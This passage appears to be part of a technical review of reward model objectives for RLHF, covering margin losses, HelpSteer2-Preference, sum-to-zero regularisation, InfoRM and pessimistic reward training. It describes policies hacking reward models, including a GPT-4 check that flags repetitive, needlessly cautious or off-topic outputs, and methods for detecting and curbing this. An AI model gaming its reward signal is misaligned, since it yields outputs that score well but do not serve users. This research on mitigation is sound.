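$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(z - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(z)$$

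Here $z$ is again the score gap, chosen minus rejected, and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first of two responses, and the margin always favours whichever response won the label. The average margin loss is

$$C(z) = p\log(1+e^{m-z}) + (1-p)\log(1+e^{m+z}).$$

Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives a quadratic equation in $e^z$, where $z$ is the reward gap. For $p = 0.8$ and a margin of $m = 1$, the loss is smallest at a gap of 2.15, compared with 1.39 without a margin.

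| Share preferring the first response | No margin | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Weight 3, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 | 4.60 |

When nearly everyone agrees, the margin is added to the reward gap. Near an even split, it multiplies the gap by $(1+e^m)/2$, which is 1.9 for a margin of 1 and 10.5 for a margin of 3. In both cases, the gap no longer equals the log-odds of agreement. With a margin of 1, for example, 80% agreement produces a gap of 2.15, which would imply 90% agreement if read as log-odds. For PPO, this is partly like lowering $\beta$, but no single value of $\beta$ reverses the effect, because a margin of 1 nearly doubles the gap for a weak preference and increases it by only about a fifth for a strong one.

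A graded margin also mixes how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. For example, nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, but only slightly. The logistic loss already gives that pair a large reward gap because the gap depends only on how many people agree, and a margin of 1 for "slightly better" widens it further. Developers should decide whether the reward depends more on strength of preference or on agreement, and they make that choice implicitly when they add a margin.

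If the weight is the same whichever response wins, it multiplies both halves of the average loss equally, so the best gap for an isolated pair does not change. If the 80% say "much better" and the 20% say "slightly better", the weights differ, the weighted odds are 12 to 1, and the best gap is $\ln 12$, or 2.48.

With one label per pair, both losses, like the plain logistic loss, keep widening the reward gap until training stops. If each pair's gap could change independently of the others, the gap for a pair with weight 3 would go through the same values three times as fast as the gap for a pair with weight 1. Since the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, the first pair's gap would end up about $\ln 3$, or 1.1, larger. When two pairs pull shared parameters in opposite directions, their weights also determine which pair prevails.

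The weighted loss puts more of its gradient on misranked pairs than the margin loss does. Take a pair labelled "much better". If the reward model scores the worse response 3 points higher, the slope is about −1.0 with the margin and −2.9 with the weight. If it scores the better response 3 points higher, the slope is still −0.5 with the margin but only −0.14 with the weight. Wang and colleagues worry that a high margin loss on correctly ranked pairs could push the model away from correct predictions. The gradient from a correctly ranked pair always widens the gap between its two scores, so any harm would have to come to other pairs through shared parameters.

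### Regression on ratings

When responses are rated individually, a simpler approach is to train the reward model to predict each rating by minimising the squared error. The error is lowest when a response's score equals its average rating, so the optimal gap between two responses' scores is the difference between their average ratings.

Regression on ratings fixes the level of the scores as well as their scale, so a developer can compare scores from different prompts to the extent that annotators use the rating scale consistently. But the gap between two responses' scores no longer reflects how much annotators agree on which is better. If every annotator gives one response a 4 and the other a 3, regression trains the model toward a gap of 1, while the logistic loss pushes the gap to grow without limit.

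Before HelpSteer2-Preference, no public dataset allowed a fair comparison of ratings and preferences, because the two came from different prompts, responses or annotators. Wang and colleagues started from HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators per prompt rated both responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then said which response they preferred and how strongly, with no option for a tie.

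Preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, but the two kinds of label were not interchangeable. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

To clean the preference data, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three differed by more than two points and another 22% where the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

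Removing the widely disputed pairs improved accuracy. Putting them back lowered the best unextrapolated model's score on RewardBench from 93.7 to 92.7. But RewardBench only tests which response a reward model scores higher, so it can't show how removing those pairs affected the size of the score gaps, which a model trained with a logistic loss learns from disagreement.

All the reward models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The last column shows Bradley-Terry models that first went through regression on helpfulness.

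| Training loss | RewardBench, trained directly | RewardBench, after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry with extrapolation | – | 94.1 |

When trained directly, the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model perform about equally well. Training first with regression on helpfulness and then with scaled Bradley-Terry on the preferences does better. A final step called ExPO extends the change in weights between those two stages in the same direction, by a factor of 1.52. Training in the reverse order scored only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in range, because Bradley-Terry scores can run from about −35 to 5 while ratings run from 0 to 4.

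These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so sampling error alone is roughly half a point. For each model, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and reported whichever of a few checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. The scaled loss beat the margin loss from both starting points, by 1.2 and 0.7 points, which is more credible than a single win. But RewardBench measures how well reward models rank responses, not how well they work in PPO.

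### The policies trained on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with three algorithms, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. PPO and REINFORCE used the reward model that scored 94.1, which combined scaled Bradley-Terry with extrapolation. REINFORCE sampled four responses per prompt and used a leave-one-out baseline, so it was effectively RLOO. DPO used no reward model, and its three versions built the plain, margin and scaled losses into the DPO objective.

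| Policy training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Only the DPO runs compare different losses under the same algorithm, and the choice of loss made almost no difference there. The three DPO versions score within 0.3 points of each other on Arena Hard, where the uncertainty is about 2.7 points either way, and all three score below the starting model. Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best, but its clearest lead is on MT-Bench, which they also used to choose checkpoints.

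The large effect in the table comes from the algorithm. With the same reward model, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's learned critic introduced bias and instability. They also found PPO more sensitive to hyperparameters, so they had to search a wider range of settings for it. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step.

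They also report a PPO run with an older regression reward model, which scores 88.8 on RewardBench. The resulting policy scored 8.71 on MT-Bench, 38.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 49.3 on Arena Hard, so the newer reward model produced a clearly better policy on two of the three benchmarks. However, the two reward models differ in base model, training data and loss, and the newer one's policy had two rounds of PPO instead of one. The result is evidence that the choice of reward model matters under PPO, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the loss.

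### Asking which preference is stronger

People who agree on which response is better may still use a rating scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by showing an annotator two preferences, A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. The weaker preference's current gap, $z_w$, then becomes the margin for the stronger one, $z_s$:

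$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(z_s - \text{sg}[z_w]\big)$$

The symbol sg means the training code treats $z_w$ as a constant. Without it, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The target still moves during training because the weaker pair's gap can grow too. Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss could explode, so they limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

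They tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In random sampling, they drew two preferences and asked which was stronger. In iterative sampling, they paired every preference with the same number of weaker ones. Only the stronger preference in each comparison receives a gradient. With two comparisons per preference in the dataset, random sampling puts each preference in four comparisons on average. The strongest preference receives a gradient from all of its comparisons, a middling one from about half and the weakest from none, so strong preferences dominate training. Iterative sampling trains on weak and strong preferences equally.

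All the policies were trained with variants of DPO, without a separate reward model or PPO. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored each response, and used the score differences to decide which preference was stronger. Accuracy in the table is how often the policy's implicit DPO reward ranks test pairs correctly. Correlation compares the gaps in implicit reward with the score differences. Win rates are against plain DPO, with responses judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model.

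| DPO variant | Accuracy | Correlation (Pearson) | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference over preference, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
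| Preference over preference, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling raised reward model accuracy eight points above the nearest baseline, while random sampling did not raise it. Yet the policy trained with iterative sampling wrote worse responses than the one trained with random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version got more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong. This raised overall accuracy because many test pairs are close, but mistakes on strong preferences seem to harm generated text more than mistakes on weak ones.

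The accuracy gain probably came from the sampling scheme rather than the strength labels. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced those labels with coin flips, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly. Win rates fell for both sampling methods, though, so the labels did carry information that helped generation.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences in a sample of 5,000 and agreed with the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time. Random sampling again had the highest win rate (62.2%), ahead of the score-difference margin (56.9%). The weighted loss had the highest accuracy (64.0%) but the lowest win rate (50.7%).

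That pattern is hard to reconcile with the RewardBench results for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the weight beat the margin. One possible explanation is specific to DPO, where the gap is $\beta$ times a difference in log-probability ratios. A margin, unlike a weight, requires a wider gap, which directly moves the policy further from the reference policy. Some of the margin's benefit may come from this extra movement, which a developer using PPO can get by lowering $\beta$ without retraining the reward model.

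The strength labels should be useful for PPO. Chittepu and colleagues give a version of their loss for an ordinary reward model but report no results for it. Because annotators compare preferences from different prompts, the labels could also help put reward gaps on a common scale across prompts, which PPO needs when one $\beta$ applies to all of them. The win rates are less likely to carry over, because under PPO the reward model's errors on the policy's new responses could outweigh a better fit to the original pairs. The warning about accuracy depends less on DPO, because any reward model can gain accuracy by ranking close pairs correctly while misjudging the ones that matter most.

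### Margins that need no extra labels

Most datasets have no strength labels, so several methods estimate a margin from other evidence. *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by implicit strength signals within groups, such as the comparisons made by one annotator, so that differences between annotators don't distort the ranking. Other methods take the margin from a model, and they differ in which pairs they give a large margin.

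In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. They used the average gap between the models' scores for the preferred and rejected responses as the margin, so clearer preferences get a larger margin. The average gap is a reasonable guide to label quality. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gap and on 16.4% of the 500 with the smallest. They attribute steadier reinforcement learning to a set of changes that also includes flipping suspect labels and smoothing uncertain ones.

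In *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also give confident pairs a larger margin. The margin grows as the model's own language head assigns the chosen response a higher probability relative to the rejected one. As printed, the formula sums over tokens, so a pair with a long rejected response would get a large margin partly because of that response's length. They report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry in preference ranking, but their method also expands the training data, and they trained the policies with DPO rather than PPO.

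Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, first had GPT-4 label preference strength. Using those labels as margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the Anthropic HH test set. For data without such labels, their method gives any pair whose score gap is below the batch average a margin equal to that average. If the code treats the average as a constant, the slope of the loss for those pairs is always at least 0.5 in size. The average rises whenever those pairs catch up, so the scores never settle.

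The weights can also come from a model, as in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which first trains an ordinary reward model and then uses the gap between its scores for the two responses to set each pair's weight in DPO.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding wider score gaps can destabilise training. Its reward models, trained with GRPO, write a critique before giving a score. When the training signal increased with the size of the gap between two responses' scores, the scores drifted to extremes and training collapsed. Training was stable when a score was rewarded only for clearing the other response's average by a set margin, and tying that margin to the labelled preference strength added 1.1 points of accuracy. Ordinary scalar models trained on the same data averaged 71.6 across two benchmarks with Bradley-Terry and 68.9 with squared-error regression. HelpSteer2-Preference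 had found that the two objectives performed equally well, but the *IRPM* data contained only preferences, without the separate ratings that best suit regression.

### A margin loss under PPO

Among papers from 2025 and 2026, *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct PPO test. Its margin is largest when two responses look alike and the reward model barely separates them, roughly the opposite of Llama 2's. The margin is computed with optimal transport, which matches the chosen and rejected responses in a batch at the lowest total cost. The definitions leave the margin's size unclear, because with the uniform weights the paper describes, no margin could exceed one divided by the batch size.

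APLOT's gains on ranking tests were large. With Gemma-2B as the base model and 40,000 training pairs, it averaged 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1 and 64.5 for Bradley-Terry. In best-of-N sampling, its gold score kept rising up to 405 responses per prompt, while several baselines levelled off or fell. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so wider gaps between them can't explain that result. However, the gold model comes from Skywork, the project that also released the training data.

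Li and colleagues ran PPO on a Llama-3-8B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, using 20,000 examples from an instruction dataset. They compared one of their own reward models with Skywork's published 8-billion-parameter reward model. The results below are accuracies, except for HumanEval, which measures how often generated code passes its tests.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | PPO with Skywork's reward model | PPO with APLOT's reward model |
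|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 44.9 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.5 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Average of all nine benchmarks | 55.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 |

The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't isolate the margin's effect. Li and colleagues trained one APLOT model from scratch and another by continuing from Skywork's own reward model, and they don't say which one PPO used. If PPO used the second, the extra training could account for some of the gain. They also report no PPO run using a plain Bradley-Terry model trained under the same settings, or one using a model trained with a fixed margin. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and no human or model judged which policy's responses were better.

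The two reward models may also score on different scales. Li and colleagues ran PPO with their software's default settings, so at the same $\beta$ the model with wider gaps between its scores would have moved its policy further from the reference. Putting both models' scores on a common scale before PPO, or tuning $\beta$ separately for each, would show whether the margin improved the reward model or only increased its effect on the policy.

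## Limiting extreme reward scores during reward model training

With one label per pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening score gaps as long as training continues, and most margin terms widen them further. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the network this growth happens, argued that it makes reward models worse on unfamiliar text, and proposed a penalty to restrain it. Two other proposals make larger changes to the objective. InfoRM passes each response through a narrow, noisy representation before scoring it, and pessimistic training lowers the scores a policy would be most likely to exploit. Researchers have tested both with PPO, whereas Hong and colleagues trained their policies with RLOO.

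### Where the gaps grow

A reward model's score is the dot product of its output weights $W$ and the last hidden state $h$, the vector in which the network summarises the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = W^\top h(x,y) = \|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The score gap between two responses is likewise $\|W\|$ times the distance between their hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between $W$ and the difference of those states. Training can widen the gap by lengthening $W$, pushing the hidden states apart, or turning their difference towards $W$.

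The norm of the reward head's weights, $W$, hardly grows during training. The gradient with respect to $W$ has size $\sigma(-z)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$, where $z$ is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are their hidden states. This stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training, when $\sigma(-z)$ is about one half, and $\sigma(-z)$ has shrunk by the time they are far apart. Initialisation gives $W$ a norm of about 1, and Hong and colleagues found that it stayed within about 2% of that in four models with four seeds each. The short training and low learning rate may also explain this result. Their 3-billion-parameter models trained for 400 steps at a learning rate that peaked at 0.000003, so with Adam, the usual optimiser, a single weight could move by roughly 0.0006, compared with its typical size of 0.02.

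The growth therefore occurs in the hidden states. The distance between chosen and rejected responses increased throughout training, and so did its variance, with a long tail of pairs very far apart. Hong and colleagues compare this to classifiers whose outputs grow until they are overconfident on their training data. They call the result over-optimisation, meaning that the reward model's accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on other data. This term is narrower than reward hacking, which also involves a policy.

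They specifically blame the spread in the length of $h$, but this part of their argument is weaker. In their plots, the lengths range from roughly 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5-3B and vary by an even smaller percentage for Llama-3.2-3B. At a fixed angle, a 7% increase in length raises a score of 3 only to 3.2. Most of the difference between scores must therefore come from the direction of $h$, so the spread in length looks more like a symptom of overfitting than its cause.

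### The sum-to-zero penalty

Batch sum-to-zero regularisation adds one term to the logistic loss. For a batch of $|B|$ pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big)$$

The quantity $\bar r$ is the average score in the batch. Differentiating $\bar r^{\,2}$ with respect to one response's hidden state gives

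$$\frac{\partial\,\bar r^{\,2}}{\partial h(x_i,y_{i,j})} = \frac{\bar r}{|B|}\,W,$$

which is the same for every response in the batch. If the average is 2, the penalty pushes every score down equally hard.

Hong and colleagues explain why the penalty restrains outliers using a different gradient, which has the response's own score in place of $\bar r$. That gradient belongs to another penalty, the average of the squared scores. A pair scored 20 and −20 adds nothing to the sum-to-zero penalty, which depends only on the sum of the two scores, but would add a large amount to the average-square penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the average-square penalty would stop the gap between a memorised pair's scores at about 5.8, while the sum-to-zero penalty sets no limit.

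As written, the penalty sets the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. A developer could do the same by subtracting a constant from the scores after training. Any improvement in ranking has to come indirectly, through the model parameters used to score every response. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which of the two penalties their code computes.

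### Five objectives on unseen data

To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward. They used it to label 51,200 pairs of UltraFeedback responses written by 17 language models. They then measured how well the trained reward models reproduced ArmoRM's preferences on four kinds of data: other responses by the same 17 models to the training prompts, responses by those models to new prompts, responses by four new models to the training prompts, and responses by the new models to new prompts.

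Hong and colleagues compared the plain logistic loss with their penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$), the hinge loss and two other losses. The normalised loss divides the gap by $\sqrt{r_c^2 + r_r^2}$ before applying the logistic loss. The margin-boosting loss adds $-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$ to the plain loss, which pushes each chosen score up and each rejected score down separately. They included this loss because they expected it to make the problem worse.

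The table averages their results over four base models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen2.5. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

| Objective | Familiar prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 83.8% | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| Hinge | 83.6% | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
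| Normalised | 81.0% | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Margin-boosting | 82.9% | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| Sum-to-zero | 84.0% | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.580 |

The sum-to-zero penalty did best on average in every column, but only by a small margin. When prompts and response models are both new, it raises τ from 0.565 to 0.580, which means that the reward model ranks 79.0% of pairs correctly instead of 78.2%. Unfamiliar response models have a much larger effect, lowering the plain loss's accuracy on new prompts by about five percentage points. Developers may therefore gain more from collecting comparisons from more models than from changing the loss.

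The margin-boosting loss did worse than the plain loss, as predicted. Because it also anchors the scores around zero, this result shows that fixing their level is not enough to improve generalisation. The normalised loss did worst. Its normalised gap cannot exceed $\sqrt 2$, which limits the predicted probability of a preference to about 80%. Doubling every score also leaves this loss unchanged, so the data no longer determine the scale of the scores, which PPO depends on.

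A later test by other researchers found no gain from the sum-to-zero penalty. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2B on 80,000 pairs and measured an average RewardBench score of 72.23 with the penalty and 72.25 without it. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for text and images, tried a similar penalty on the summed scores of each pair, at strengths up to 0.1, and left it out of the final recipe.

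Xie and colleagues analyze the same gradient as Hong and colleagues but identify a different problem. Because the gradient grows with the distance between the two responses' hidden states, two pairs that the model misranks equally badly can receive very different updates. Pairs that differ by one wrong step in a proof or a program have similar hidden states, so they receive the weakest updates. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. This doesn't change the optimal reward gap for a pair considered alone. NormBT raised the RewardBench average to 73.57 and the reasoning score from 75.41 to 80.71. In best-of-N sampling with up to 402 responses, reward models trained with NormBT also selected responses with higher gold scores. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy with PPO.

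An older way to regularise hidden states is to keep training the reward model to generate text while it learns to score responses. Yang and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and found that it helps reward models generalise to data that differ from their training data.

### The policies trained with RLOO

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with RLOO against each of two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the plain loss and one with the penalty. The score each policy was trained on kept rising. The gold reward also rose for both policies during the first half of training, but then stalled under the plain loss while continuing to rise under the penalty. The difference was modest, since nearly all gold reward values in the second half lay between 0.85 and 1 on their normalised scale.

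The second experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and no gold reward. The model trained with the plain loss was Skywork's published checkpoint, and Hong and colleagues trained the model with the penalty on Skywork's data. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with wrong ones. The wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted in the hard pairs, and the correct response is in the easy pairs.

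| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's checkpoint) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raises accuracy on hard pairs but lowers it about as much on easy ones, so overall accuracy barely changes. This is the expected pattern for a reward model that relies less on length and formatting. Hong and colleagues prefer this trade-off because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts a policy's quality, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

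They then trained another 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO against Skywork's model and against the penalised model with λ = 0.001. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate that corrects for length.

| Policy | Average response length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO (SFT) | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| RLOO, plain loss | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| RLOO, sum-to-zero penalty | 1,337 | 9.02% |

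The responses are 39% shorter than under the plain loss, which is a large difference and fits the RM-Bench results. The win rates differ by only 0.61 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone could account for that. (The 7% gain in the paper's abstract is relative to 8.41.)

This comparison has two weaknesses. The reward models came from different training runs, so the penalty may not be the only difference between them. Their scores also appear to be on different scales. During RLOO, the average score moved between about −11 and −5 under Skywork's model but only between −1 and 1 under the penalised model, while β was 0.05 in both runs. The KL penalty was therefore probably weaker relative to the scores in Skywork's run. A weaker reward signal from the penalised model wouldn't explain the shorter responses, though, because the policy trained with it moved much further from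 the SFT policy's response length than the other policy did. The gold-reward experiment is less affected by this scale problem because its average scores covered similar ranges.

### An information bottleneck

InfoRM, first published in 2024, restricts the information about a response that the reward model can use to score it. Miao, Ding and colleagues describe an extended version and test it with PPO in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025).

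The language model no longer feeds its hidden state straight into the score. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers, and the code adds random noise of that size to the means. A small network turns the resulting vector $s$ into a score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(s_c) - r(s_r)\big) + \lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\text{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

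The second term penalizes the KL divergence between each response's distribution of $s$ and a standard normal distribution, which is the same for all responses. This penalty is separate from PPO's KL penalty. It increases when the mean moves away from zero or the noise is reduced. The scoring network can't compensate for small differences between means by magnifying them, because it would magnify the noise as well. Training therefore preserves a distinction between responses only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the added penalty.

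With four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, InfoRM matched a plain reward model on data similar to its training data and scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher on RewardBench. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports larger accuracy gains from another probabilistic method, including 13.3 points on HHH Alignment, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

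Miao and colleagues also noticed that the vectors $s$ make some reward hacking visible. GPT-4 flagged responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, and these lay far from the SFT policy's responses. They therefore propose an extra penalty during PPO, which takes the place of the KL penalty:

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over SFT responses. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where SFT responses vary little. The policy can change its wording freely as long as the reward model's representations of its responses stay close to those of SFT responses. Because the developer computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once, this penalty doesn't need a reference policy in memory.

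GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with PPO policies trained with a plain reward model and a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Base model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with distance penalty, helpfulness | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
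| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

These are the strongest PPO results for any method in this section. The bottleneck alone doesn't replace a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM lost to the baseline on two of the four models. Win rates on these prompts also declined late in training, a sign of remaining reward hacking. Adding the distance penalty put InfoRM ahead in every case.

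The large wins on helpfulness may partly reflect a weak baseline. On Llama 3, InfoRM's lead over the plain reward model was smaller when the plain model was used without a KL penalty (40.5% wins and 20.1% losses), which suggests that the penalty was too strong for those prompts. Miao and colleagues chose the penalty's coefficient by hand from eight values. A single value strong enough to prevent reward hacking on harmlessness prompts could easily have limited helpfulness.

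### An indicator of hacking

The same distance gives a running measure of hacking, the Mahalanobis outlier probability. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Pass responses from the SFT policy and the current policy through InfoRM to obtain their vectors $s$.
2. Compute each current response's squared Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses.
3. Compare that number with a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as $s$ has dimensions. This is the distribution that squared distances would follow if the vectors were normally distributed.
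4. Report the share of responses so distant that fewer than 1% of SFT responses should lie as far out.

With 128 dimensions, the average squared distance under the normal assumption is 128 and the 1% cutoff is about 168, so the indicator should be around 1% for an unchanged policy. In Miao and colleagues' runs, the indicator started low and then rose sharply with a plain reward model, but stayed low with InfoRM. They also used the indicator to choose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ (0.1 for both) and to decide when to stop PPO early.

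The indicator measures novelty, so it would also flag a policy whose responses had become unusual because they were better. It can miss a response that exploits a scoring error but has a representation close to those of SFT responses. It also needs an InfoRM model, because outliers in a plain reward model's hidden states didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. The assumption of a normal distribution holds only approximately. Miao and colleagues remove extreme samples and apply a further mapping before the test, so the 1% baseline is worth checking on new SFT responses.

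### Pessimistic reward training

Miao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, their distance penalty is a form of pessimism. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $s$, and the data only narrow the weights down to a region. The lowest score that any weights in that region would give a response is then its fitted score minus a multiple of its distance from the SFT responses. The proof doesn't strictly cover InfoRM, because its scoring network isn't linear.

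Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary trained reward model and fine-tunes it against a simulated opponent. For each prompt, the SFT policy writes 64 responses and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a reference response, while continuing to fit the preference data:

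$$\min_r\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}}) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The opponent doesn't need training, because its best choice is by definition the highest-scoring of 64 samples. If the reward model has overrated a response and no comparison in the data supports the high score, training lowers the score until another response scores highest.

When the data do support the score, minimizing the total loss balances the two terms. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If the best and reference responses look just like the chosen and rejected responses in the data, and both terms are averages, the total loss at a reward gap of $z$ is $\log(1+e^{-z}) + 0.1z$. This is lowest at $z = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, even when every label agrees. PET therefore limits gaps directly, unlike the sum-to-zero penalty.

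They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but not the one trained on the pessimistic model, which shows that a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean that a policy is bad. The practical gain is less clear, since ordinary PPO with a KL penalty did almost as well as PET without one. PET had a clearer advantage at writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary PPO. The true reward there was another language model's estimate of sentiment,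 which is a much simpler target than human preference.

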